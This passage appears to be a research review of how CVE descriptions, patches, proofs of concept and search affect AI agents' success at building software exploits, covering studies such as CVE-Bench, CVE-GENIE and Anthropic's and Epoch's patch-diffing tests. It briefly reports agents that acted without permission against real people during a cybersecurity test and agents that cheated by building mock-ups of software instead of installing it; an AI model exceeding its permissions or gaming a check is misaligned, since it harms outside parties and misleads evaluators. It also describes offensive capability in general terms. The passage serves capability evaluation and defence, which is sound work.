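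Open access is the most realistic choice for a test of misuse, but it depends on that review catching every lookup, and it also risks harm outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test and found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by writing tasks that have no published solution. The security company Irregular keeps a private set of such challenges. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hardest tier rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Public write-ups cannot explain this rise, so it is good evidence that models had become more skilled. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a newer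 test, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in current, off-the-shelf systems. Such tests measure the ability to find and exploit zero-days. They show little about how much an agent gains from an advisory or a published exploit, because there is none to read.

An evaluator could also let the agent search only an archived copy of the web from a chosen date. None of these organisations describes doing this in its cybersecurity tests, although it would suit known vulnerabilities well. For React2Shell, an archive from the evening of 3 December 2025 would contain the advisory and the patch but no real proof of concept, while one from two days later would also contain working code and many fakes. Running the same agent on both would show how much the published code added, without removing the rest of the public record. The main difficulty would be finding archives complete enough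 to include the code repositories and mailing lists where this material first appears.

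## Experiments that vary how much public information the model receives

Researchers can also give the model documents directly instead of having it search. If a model tries to exploit the same flaw first with only the CVE description and then with the patch as well, the change in its success rate shows how much the patch helped. A model without a search tool cannot fetch a finished exploit, which removes the main doubt about the 2024 GPT-4 result. The drawback is that the researchers find and choose the documents, which a real agent would have to do itself.

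### One hundred web flaws at three stages of disclosure

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. The researchers chose 100 flaws in open-source web applications, with CVE entries from 2017 to 2024, and spent more than 600 hours setting up vulnerable copies. The flaws belong to five common types, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. The study tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, in nearly 3,000 trials. Neither model had tools. Each wrote a proof of concept from a prompt, and the researchers ran it by hand.

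In the first stage, the prompt contained only the CVE description, as on the day a flaw becomes public. The second stage added the patch, and the third added the full source code of every file that the patch changed. A flaw counted as solved only if all three of a model's attempts worked, a much stricter rule than pass@5.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each solved 8 of the 100 flaws from the description alone. With the patch, GPT-4o solved 13 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 20. With the changed files as well, GPT-4o solved 21 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 34.

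The eight early successes depended on unusually informative descriptions. Three spelled out how to exploit the flaw. The other five made the cause clear, for instance by naming the vulnerable component and its parameters, and in those cases the application had no further defences. Most descriptions are less helpful. According to *AutoEG* (2026), which covers attacks on known web application flaws, they tend to omit the exact trigger conditions, the request structure and the set-up the attack requires. The references linked from the entry may contain some of this information, but it is scattered, with a paragraph of explanation in one place and a sample request or code fragment in another.

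The patch helped because it points to the faulty code and often reveals the cause. The changed files show more of how data moves through the program and which checks it has to pass. Even so, both models failed on most of the flaws, and Zhao and colleagues examined the failures to find out why.

In most failures, the prompt lacked information the model needed. In 64 of GPT-4o's 79 failures and 57 of DeepSeek-R1's 66, it did not show the whole route from a publicly accessible page to the vulnerable code. In 48 of GPT-4o's failures and 44 of DeepSeek-R1's, it lacked part of the path that an attacker's input takes through the program, including any filters that might alter the input. Many prompts lacked both. A patch may change a single file deep inside an application, and that file may not show which page leads to it.

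The missing code was public, since the applications were open source. The researchers traced the relevant code by hand and added it to the prompts, which raised the totals to 38 for GPT-4o and 54 for DeepSeek-R1. Giving the models only the relevant functions worked 9 to 13 percentage points better than giving them whole files, perhaps because the extra code distracted them.

The extra code helped most with cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. GPT-4o's success on these flaws rose by 41 points. The hard part of such an attack is often knowing the right address and fields, which the added code contained. Success on command injection, in which the attacker gets the server to run system commands, rose by only 7 points. The application often transforms the input several times before using it, and the models failed to follow these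 changes even when given the code.

In the last phase, the researchers added step-by-step instructions, worked examples and feedback from test runs. GPT-4o then solved 68 flaws and DeepSeek-R1 solved 72. The models also had the hand-picked code, so it is unclear how much the added help would have achieved with the public documents alone.

The rise from 8% to 34% is good evidence that patches and source code help a model that can't look anything up or run anything. An agent with a copy of the code could collect much of the missing context itself, so 34% probably understates what an agent built on DeepSeek-R1 could do. The 72% figure probably overstates it, because experts chose the code and helped run the feedback.

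The study also didn't require a working exploit for success. For SQL injection, provoking a database error could be enough. Some of the flaws were old enough that the models may have seen exploits for them in training. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by giving a model only the CVE number, and it produced attacks on the wrong flaws. That check is fairly weak, because a model could remember an exploit without remembering its CVE number.

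The US national vulnerability database has since accepted 14 of the new proofs of concept and Exploit-DB has accepted 9, so a later agent could find them by searching.

### What a description adds for an agent with tools

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger test by the Illinois group that ran the GPT-4 study, uses 40 critical flaws in web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. In the zero-day setting, an agent receives the application's address and a list of eight acceptable outcomes, such as reading the server's files or logging in as the administrator. The one-day setting adds the description from the national vulnerability database. The team tested three agent designs, all running on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and gave each five attempts per flaw.

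The best success rates were 13% without the description and 25% with it, or about 5 and 10 of the 40 flaws. The paper's results and conclusion give these figures, but its introduction gives 13% as the best result with the description (the "one-day" setting), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. Its logs showed that it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry, and the grader accepted any route to one of the eight outcomes. In a payroll application, for instance, AutoGPT got in through the login form, although the catalogued flaw was on another page. A description can therefore steer an agent away from the easiest way in, and the zero-day score partly reflects flaws that the benchmark was not designed to test.

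The gap was much larger in the same group's work on teams of agents, where Zhu and colleagues also tested a single GPT-4 agent on their 14 flaws. Within five attempts, it exploited roughly three quarters of the flaws when given their descriptions and about a fifth without them. But the agent with the descriptions also received the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and most of the failed prompts in the 100-flaw study lacked similar information. The descriptions alone might have helped much less.

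Agents can also identify the right CVE but fail to exploit it. In one test from *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), agents attacked a server running a version of Apache with a known flaw. In most runs, they found the relevant CVE information but did not produce a working attack. In some, they found the CVE number almost immediately but then pursued other ideas. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), which covers 80 web flaws, reports that agents could run exploit code but still fail to trigger the flaw. They also did poorly when the information was incomplete.

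Scores on CVE-Bench have since risen sharply. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a page that collects published results, lists a first-attempt success rate of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The page does not indicate whether the model received the vulnerability descriptions. In either setting, its score exceeds GPT-4o's by far more than the descriptions raised scores in 2025, although the agent software probably differed too. A 90% score also leaves little room to measure the benefit of additional information.

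### Hints about the type and place of a flaw

Warnings from automated scanners often tell a maintainer only the type of suspected flaw and its location in the code. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested whether agents could turn this limited information into a working attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, already an old model when the study appeared, and attempted the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench. For each flaw, they received a category of weakness, a file name and a range of lines. They had no internet access and did not see the CVE description, the patch or any proof of concept.

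Without the hints, the agents exploited 10% of the flaws in five runs. A single agent with the hints exploited 17.5%, and a team of specialised agents exploited 30%.

However, the better-informed agents also had the application's complete source code, which the others lacked, and no run supplied the code without the hints. The 1.75-fold gain was an increase from 4 flaws to 7, and it comes from comparing agents of different designs. Within the team's own system, the increase was larger, from 4 flaws to 12, but the source code and hints were again added together, along with an extra agent to read the code.

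The hints were also better than most scanners would provide, because Sajadi and colleagues worked out each location by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits. The agents never saw those documents, but they benefited from what an expert had learned by reading them.

ZeroDayBench tests how well agents repair flaws, and it separates the type of a flaw from other information. According to Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub, a site that collects benchmark results, agents must fix 22 critical flaws copied from real CVEs into other software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, passed 12.8% of the tests with no hint, 32.9% when told the category of weakness, 78.0% at the one-day level, and 95.7% with full information. So the category alone can help a great deal, at least with repairs. The effect on attacks may be smaller, because someone who knows the faulty line is close to a fix but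 may still be far from an exploit.

The failures in the AXE study support that caution. Sajadi and colleagues analysed 25 of them and often found several causes in one case. The agents misunderstood what the flaw allowed in 15 cases, attacked the wrong part of the application in 11, and skipped a necessary step, such as logging in or changing a setting, in 11. The flaw's category sometimes misled them. For example, an agent told that a flaw involved access to files outside the permitted folder might assume that it could only read files, when the real attack was to create or delete one. A good advisory or a working proof of concept would often have cleared this up.

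### Rebuilding exploits from the whole public record

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that starts from a CVE number and gathers the documents itself. It follows the links in the entry and downloads the source code of the vulnerable version. It also collects the description, the category of weakness, the patch and the text of any advisories, including any proofs of concept. One agent condenses all this into a short reference file. Others install the software, write an exploit and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. Critic agents review the work because the models sometimes cheated, such as by building a mock-up of the software instead of installing it.

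The team ran the system on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, with up to three attempts at each. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both released in April 2025. Their training data ended before any of the flaws became public, so memory of published exploits cannot explain the result.

The effect of the published proofs of concept is less clear. For the 25 most common types of flaw, the success rate calculated from the paper's breakdown was 56% when the advisory included a proof of concept and 43% when it did not. The difference was large for information leaks (15 of 20 with a proof of concept, 5 of 23 without) and absent for cross-site scripting, in which a site runs an attacker's script in another user's browser. Across all 841 flaws, however, the success rate was higher without a proof of concept.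 Those flaws made up about 49% of the set but 54% of the successes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a proof of concept, because flaws with a public one may also differ in difficulty from those without.

Ullah and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced reliably with the full record. The system had the source code in every condition. It reproduced 11 flaws without the advisories and proofs of concept, 10 with those documents but no patch, and 9 with only the description. Without the patch, the agents often searched through irrelevant code until they ran out of budget. Without the advisory, they mostly had trouble installing the software correctly and confirming that the attack had worked.

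On these flaws, the patch mattered about as much as the advisory and any exploit code in it. One reason is that developers often add a test to a patch to make sure the flaw does not return. The test has to trigger the flaw, so it can serve as a proof of concept. When the team hid the advisory for a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that processes database queries, the agents worked out the attack from the developers' test at a cost of $0.67. With only the description, they needed two runs and $4.50.

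The description-only condition is also fairly close to the one missing from the GPT-4 study. A success rate of 9 in 15 suggests that agents a year after that study could often succeed without a published exploit, at least on easy flaws. But the team chose these 15 because the system could already solve them, and success on harder flaws may depend more on the documents.

How the system organised its work mattered even more than the documents. When Ullah and colleagues gave all the tasks to a single o3 agent, it reproduced none of the 15 flaws, even with the complete record. The full team of agents reproduced 5 when it worked without the feedback that let agents correct their mistakes.

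A search tool might have prevented some of the failures in the large run. The agents did not get past installation for any of the flaws in Discourse, a program for running online forums, because the project's introductory file only links to instructions elsewhere and the agents could not open them. An agent with web access could have read those instructions without looking up an exploit.

A later system, *FORGE* (2026), attempted 603 CVEs at an average cost of $1.50. It triggered the flaw in 409 cases (67.8%) but gained full control in only 33 of those. Because it attacked applications generated for the test, its score does not show that it would beat CVE-GENIE on the original software.

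Turning a proof of concept into a working exploit is especially hard for memory errors. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but withheld the patch. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, producing working exploits for 157 tasks (17%) within two hours each, while GPT-5.5 produced them for 120. The tests ran with the standard defences and the models' own safeguards switched off. An AI judge rejected any run in which the agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit, so the scores don't measure what an attacker could gain by copying.

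More information still helps current models with such targets. In a November 2026 test without web search, *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 exploited 5 of 20 flaws when it could compare the vulnerable program with the patched one, and 2 when it could not.

### Switching retrieval on and off

Few experiments in security change only whether an agent can retrieve documents. Abed, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Domain-Specific Retrieval Agents*, recast hacking-contest challenges as retrieval tasks, where a model must infer the answer from text and code. They compared five models on three sets of challenges and found that results differed greatly across sets and types of challenge. These results help show which models use evidence well, but not how much retrieval improves a model's performance.

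The closest thing to a clean test is part of Zhu and colleagues' work on teams of agents. Each specialist agent handled one kind of attack and had five or six documents that the researchers had collected from the web, apparently about that kind of attack in general. The researchers made sure that the agents did not look up the flaws with a search engine. When they removed the documents and kept the rest of the system, the success rate of individual runs fell from 18% to about 9%, while pass@5 fell from 42% to about 34%, a difference of roughly one flaw in the set of 14.

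The documents seem to have made the agents more reliable at attacks they could already manage occasionally, without adding many new ones. With so few flaws tested, this is only suggestive. The agents used a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The team later tried o3 in the same system and saw no improvement, whereas a newer model did much better on CVE-Bench.

Human contest players look up general notes of this kind in blogs and personal wikis. The system in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) automates this search. It compares the code in a challenge with a prepared collection of technical notes and passes the two closest matches to the model. Once the model has an idea for an attack, the system looks for notes that fit the idea. Retrieving general notes is very different from looking up the answer to the same challenge, as agents did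 when Lee and colleagues gave them web search.

Lee and colleagues also told an agent to rely on its own reasoning and not to use anything it knew about the particular challenge. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, its successes fell from 49 of 360 attempts to 35. The instruction applied to both remembered and retrieved solutions, so the drop does not show how much either contributed. A model may also be unable to ignore what it has learned, even when told to.

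*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten practice machines, using a search engine that filtered out the machines' flags and known write-ups. The best model completed 35% of the intermediate steps on average. Every model had the same filtered search, so the results don't show how much searching helped, and a price limit excluded the most expensive models. The results suggest that general information on the web was not enough for mid-priced models to complete these fairly easy machines.

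### Information supplied and success

The table shows the best agent's result for CVE-Bench and the result after three rounds of attempts for CVE-GENIE. A plus sign means the model also received the material in that study's first row.

| Study | Model | Information supplied | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-R1 | CVE description | 8%; 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-R1 | + patch | 13%; 20% |
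| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-R1 | + patch and changed files | 21%; 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-R1 | + patch and hand-picked functions | 38%; 54% |
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench | GPT-4o | Running application | 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues, CVE-Bench | GPT-4o | + CVE description | 25% |
| Sajadi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Running application | 10% |
| Sajadi and colleagues | GPT-4o, single agent | + source code, type and place of flaw | 17.5% |
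| Sajadi and colleagues | GPT-4o, team of agents | + source code, type and place of flaw | 30% |
| Ullah and colleagues | o3 and o4-mini | Source code and CVE description | 60% |
| Ullah and colleagues | o3 and o4-mini | + advisory and proof of concept | 67% |
| Ullah and colleagues | o3 and o4-mini | + patch | 73% |
| Ullah and colleagues | o3 and o4-mini | + advisory, proof of concept and patch | 100% |
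| Zhu and colleagues, teams of agents | GPT-4 | Running application | About 34% |
| Zhu and colleagues, teams of agents | GPT-4 | + general documents | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | Source code, description and triggering input | 17% |

Rows from different studies cannot be compared directly, even where the models seem to have received the same information. Models given a CVE description scored 8% in the study of 100 web flaws and 60% in the CVE-GENIE test. In the first study, the models had no source code at that stage, could not try anything out, and had to succeed in all three attempts on randomly chosen flaws. CVE-GENIE had the source code, newer models and a machine to experiment on. It needed only one success in up to three runs, and was tested only on flaws it had already solved. The studies also define success differently, from provoking an error message to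 running code on a protected system, which is why the strongest model in the table has one of the lowest scores.

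## Exploits built from patches, without a published exploit to copy

A vendor can delay its advisory, and a researcher can keep a proof of concept private, but the vendor has to give users the patch. The patch is therefore often the most detailed information about a flaw that an attacker can count on finding. In 2026, Anthropic and the research organisation Epoch AI each tested whether models could build working exploits from patches without a published exploit to copy.

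### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A fix usually changes the code at or near the fault. Suppose a program copies a visitor's text into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, and the fix adds a check. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the new check and can infer that the old version mishandles text that is too long. The attacker still has to work out how to get such text to that code, and whether the error can do more than crash the program.

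Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It also works on closed-source software, because an attacker can compare the compiled programs from before and after an update. This is harder because compiled programs lack the variable names and much of the structure that make source code easier to follow.

Patch diffing has mostly been slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests, cites the 2017 WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Some flaws, such as React2Shell, have been exploited much faster.

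Open-source projects have a further problem, because a fix can appear in the public code before users can install it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tries to keep such fixes inconspicuous by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also restricts access to the bug reports until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

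Mozilla has also gone back to withholding its regression tests until the patched version is out, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026). Developers add these tests to make sure that a flaw does not return, and CVE-GENIE's agents worked out one attack from such a test. With all this held back, an attacker who looks for a Firefox flaw before the release may find only a few changed lines of code and a bland description.

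### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues tested six Claude models on 18 fixes for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript in web pages. Mozilla had shipped the fixes in Firefox 148 and 149, in February and March 2026.

The models worked on an isolated Linux machine with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. For each flaw, a model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the regression test from the code change and withheld the advisory, the confidential bug report and the demonstration that the flaw's finder had sent to Mozilla.

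In the first stage of the test, the model had to write a proof of concept that crashed the old engine but not the patched one, which confirmed that it had hit the right flaw. In the second, it had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to read. The exploit also had to work only on the old engine.

For Windows, the researchers chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each lets someone with an ordinary account gain more control of the machine than they should have. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, a reconstruction of the old code, a list of the changed functions, and Microsoft's public labels for functions. They also received the public advisory, which gave the type of flaw, its severity and answers to common questions.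 An attacker could have had roughly the same material on the day of the patch.

Each model could experiment on a running copy of Windows Server 2025, again without network access. To grade an attack, the researchers rebuilt the submitted program and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh machine. A working exploit had to gain full control of the system. An AI grader then read the code and reran the attack to rule out cheating and to confirm that the model had used the assigned flaw.

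The table gives results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest released model in the study. Each model had three runs per flaw at each stage.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

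The other released models did worse. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each built one Firefox exploit, and the remaining two models built none. Opus 4.5 turned only 2 of the 18 Firefox patches into a crash. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 crashes but no exploit.

Opus 4.8 was close to Mythos Preview at producing crashes but far behind at producing exploits. It could usually work out from a patch what the flaw was and how to trigger it. In several Windows runs it gained read and write access to the kernel's memory, but it could not combine these steps to take over the machine. A published exploit contains the steps that Opus 4.8 was missing, so public exploit code would probably help a model of that level more than it would help Mythos Preview. Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

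Copying is very unlikely to explain the results. The models could not go online, and all the Windows flaws date from after their training data ended. The dates for Firefox are less complete. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 January 2026 as the latest training cutoff for a group of models that included Mythos Preview. At least half of the Firefox fixes became public no more than 19 days before a release on 24 February or later, which means 5 February at the earliest, so Mythos Preview cannot have seen those fixes in training.

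### Speed, cost and reliability

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, and 13 of its 14 crashes within 40 minutes. It had its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release that fixed the first flaw it exploited.

On Windows, the first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 came within six hours. They cost about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Windows users can at least install a patch on the day it becomes public, but many do not. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly fast updating. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

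The Firefox times come from the fastest successful run on each flaw, and each exploit time is the sum of the fastest crash time and the fastest second-stage time. A single run would usually take longer, and might fail. But an attacker can start many runs at once and use whichever finishes first, so the fastest run is a reasonable guide to how much warning defenders get. It doesn't reflect the attacker's full cost, which includes the failed runs.

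The researchers checked reliability by running three of the models 50 times on each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 7 of the 18 flaws in every run. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one flaw.

### How far the results carry over to real attacks

The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running by itself. In the full browser, the engine runs inside a sandbox, which limits what a web page can do to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who took over the engine would normally need a second flaw to get out. The Windows exploits did take over the whole machine, but an attacker must already be able to run programs on it to use them.

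The researchers also told the model which change was the security fix. A real attacker has to find it among all the other changes in a large project, and the developers may have deliberately given it a dull description. Xiao and colleagues point out that, besides building the exploit, attackers have to find targets, deliver it and avoid detection.

Anthropic ran its public models with their safeguards off, so the results show what those models can do. An ordinary customer might have got less from them.

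An outside benchmark also shows a large gap between Mythos Preview and the other models. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, gives a model the patches for 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the vulnerable versions. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine process on 21 of them. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard software, though one did twice with a privately developed system. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the benchmark's creators then verified the results and records.

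Some of those flaws are several years old, so Mythos Preview's training data may have included exploits for them. But in at least one case the model did something new. The public exploits for a 2023 flaw worked only some of the time, and the model built one that worked almost every time. According to Lee, there was no public information about using its technique for this exploit. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

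### An open-weight model against the full browser

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test on the complete Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The test used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The model also had to find the security fixes itself.

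Open-weight models caught up quickly. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. By September, another Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that such models had arrived. It found that GLM 5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself.

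According to KIberblick, Epoch gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all public information available up to that version's release date. Epoch told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, but gave it no further help. The model had to recognise which changes mattered for security, choose the flaws and plan the attack. The test ran offline, so the model could not look up anything published later.

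The aim was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attack like this could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt could run for up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

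Ament and colleagues describe one attempt in which GLM 5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory error in Firefox and used the flaw to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still blocked its access to the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed, and added further stages until visiting the page was enough for the exploit to work.

Compute for each Firefox version cost about $1,000. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker would probably spend somewhere between the two amounts per version. Attackers can use the web instead of an offline copy of the public record, but they would probably need some trial and error before an agent worked this reliably. Once they had a working system, each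 new version would cost much less.

### The second flaw, and the failure on Chrome

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined a flaw that GLM 5.3 had found through a published fix with a second flaw that nobody had made public. The first gave the model limited control of the browser, and the second let it reach the user's files from there. According to KIberblick, the model found the second flaw again by itself in every attempt.

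Several versions shared the same unpublished weakness, so the six successes behind the perfect score are not six separate demonstrations. Without the second flaw, the fixes would probably not have been enough to break into the newest versions. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder, but it is not known whether GLM 5.3 could also break into version 159.0.

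Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on compute there too. Ament and colleagues warn that this failure is not strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. It does suggest that access to fixes is not enough by itself, since much of Chrome's code is also open source and a capable model with a large budget still did not get a comparable result. Mythos Preview's success on V8 does not contradict this, because ExploitBench tests the engine without the rest of the browser.

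Antipov reports that Mozilla found signs that GLM 5.3 could use certain fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had discovered. Since February, Mozilla has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for flaws in Firefox, and it has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Each fix protects people who have updated, but it also gives attackers a clue they can use against people who haven't. With that clue, a weaker model may be able to exploit a flaw it could not have found on its own.

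Epoch expects the problem to spread beyond open-source software as models get better at turning compiled programs back into readable code. Anthropic's Windows results show that Mythos Preview could already work from compiled files, but Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can. According to KIberblick, Epoch is especially worried about routers and phones, whose updates can take weeks or months to arrive. Mozilla and Google have moved their browsers to weekly releases.

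Outside these experiments, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits. This is more concrete than the earlier suggestion from Google's analysts that attackers might be using models in this way, but it does not show how well the tool works.

### When nobody has published an exploit

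The security company Anyday argues that the absence of a public exploit is no longer a good reason to delay installing a patch. Organisations cannot install every patch at once, so they often start with the flaws that attackers seem most likely to use, and they can treat a public exploit as one sign of urgency.

*“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (Anyday Security, 2026) describes giving GLM 5.3 only the advisory and patch for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. The model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them. Anyday then searched public databases and code repositories, and found no public exploit for 80% of the flaws the model had built a working exploit for. Anyday reports a median cost of $25.42.

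These figures come from a vendor's article promoting its own exploit service. Anyday gives neither the number of working exploits nor the exact number of flaws attempted, so the 80% is a share of an unknown total, and there is no success rate to compare with Anthropic's. The low median cost is also hard to interpret, because if it includes runs that ended in a crash, it can't be compared with the $2,000 Anthropic paid for each Windows exploit. Anyday does, however, report one example of taking control of a Linux machine for $48.65.

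The 80% figure is roughly what Anyday should have found if GLM 5.3 did equally well on flaws with and without public exploit code, because most flaws never get any. The result is consistent with a model that does not need public exploits. But Anyday withheld those exploits in every case, so it did not measure how much they would have helped.

Anthropic's study gives better evidence that the usual warning signs are becoming less reliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to crash the system, and it gained full control through one from Microsoft's lowest category. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult and may need to change. But a crash is well short of an attack, so these results do not show that Microsoft was wrong about all 13.

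For models this strong, the patch is often the most useful public document. A flaw with a public patch but no public exploit is therefore riskier to leave unpatched than it was when an expert needed several weeks to build the exploit. It is still less risky than a flaw with a public exploit, because even Mythos Preview failed to build exploits for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. A good public exploit is also free to download, and people with weaker models, or no model, can use it.

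### When a rumour is enough

An attacker may not even need the finished patch. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described a case in which developers had shared a security fix for discussion, which would normally lead to a release within a week or two (Willison, 2026). Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside the permitted folders. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories for new fixes.

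Madhavapeddy then tried to find the flaw with AI agents, giving them only a rough idea of it. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found it. Madhavapeddy, quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), says this would have made it possible to exploit the flaw "well before the public patch was available".

This is one maintainer's account. The timing could have been a coincidence, because websites constantly receive automated probes, many for this same common type of flaw. The test with the agents is more direct evidence, but Madhavapeddy already knew about the flaw. Someone who had heard only a rumour might have had trouble choosing the right hint or telling the real flaw from an agent's false alarms.

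Even so, the Epoch study makes the account plausible, because GLM 5.3 repeatedly found an unpublished flaw there without any rumour to guide it. A rough description directs an agent to the part of a large program it should examine, which can save it a lot of searching. Willison points out that this is a problem for open-source projects that rely on an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Developers have to discuss the flaw to repair it, and a careless remark may now be enough to give it away.

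Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-transfer program rclone, wrote in a comment that Willison quotes that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He said about three quarters of the recent reports contained something worth examining. GitHub used to assign a CVE number within two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood was releasing fixes before the numbers were assigned.

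Because of that delay, anyone who searches for the flaw by its CVE number will find nothing for several weeks, even though the repaired code is already public. An agent that watches the project's code has a head start over agents and defenders that wait for the catalogue.

### How much the agents would gain from search

None of these tests measured the benefit of a search tool. Anthropic's researchers collected the patches, prepared the comparisons and gave them to the model. Epoch's test was closer to a real search, because GLM 5.3 had to find the relevant fixes in a large public record, but Epoch had assembled that record in advance. Neither study reports how the same model would have done on the same software without access to the fixes.

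That comparison would be especially useful for Firefox, since GLM 5.3 can evidently find some flaws without a fix to guide it. If it could have built the whole attack from unpublished flaws for a few thousand dollars more, the fixes only saved it money and time. The closest evidence is from the CyberBinGym test, where GPT-5.6 did better when it had the patched program to compare, but the sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

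Search may add little for well-known projects. Any competent attacker can find Mozilla's public code repository, and the hard part is recognising which change fixes a vulnerability and building an exploit from it. Search could help more with obscure products, where the old version, the update and the advisory may be on different sites, or when an attacker has found an unfamiliar machine and does not yet know what software it runs.

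## What models refuse, and whether retrieved text changes it

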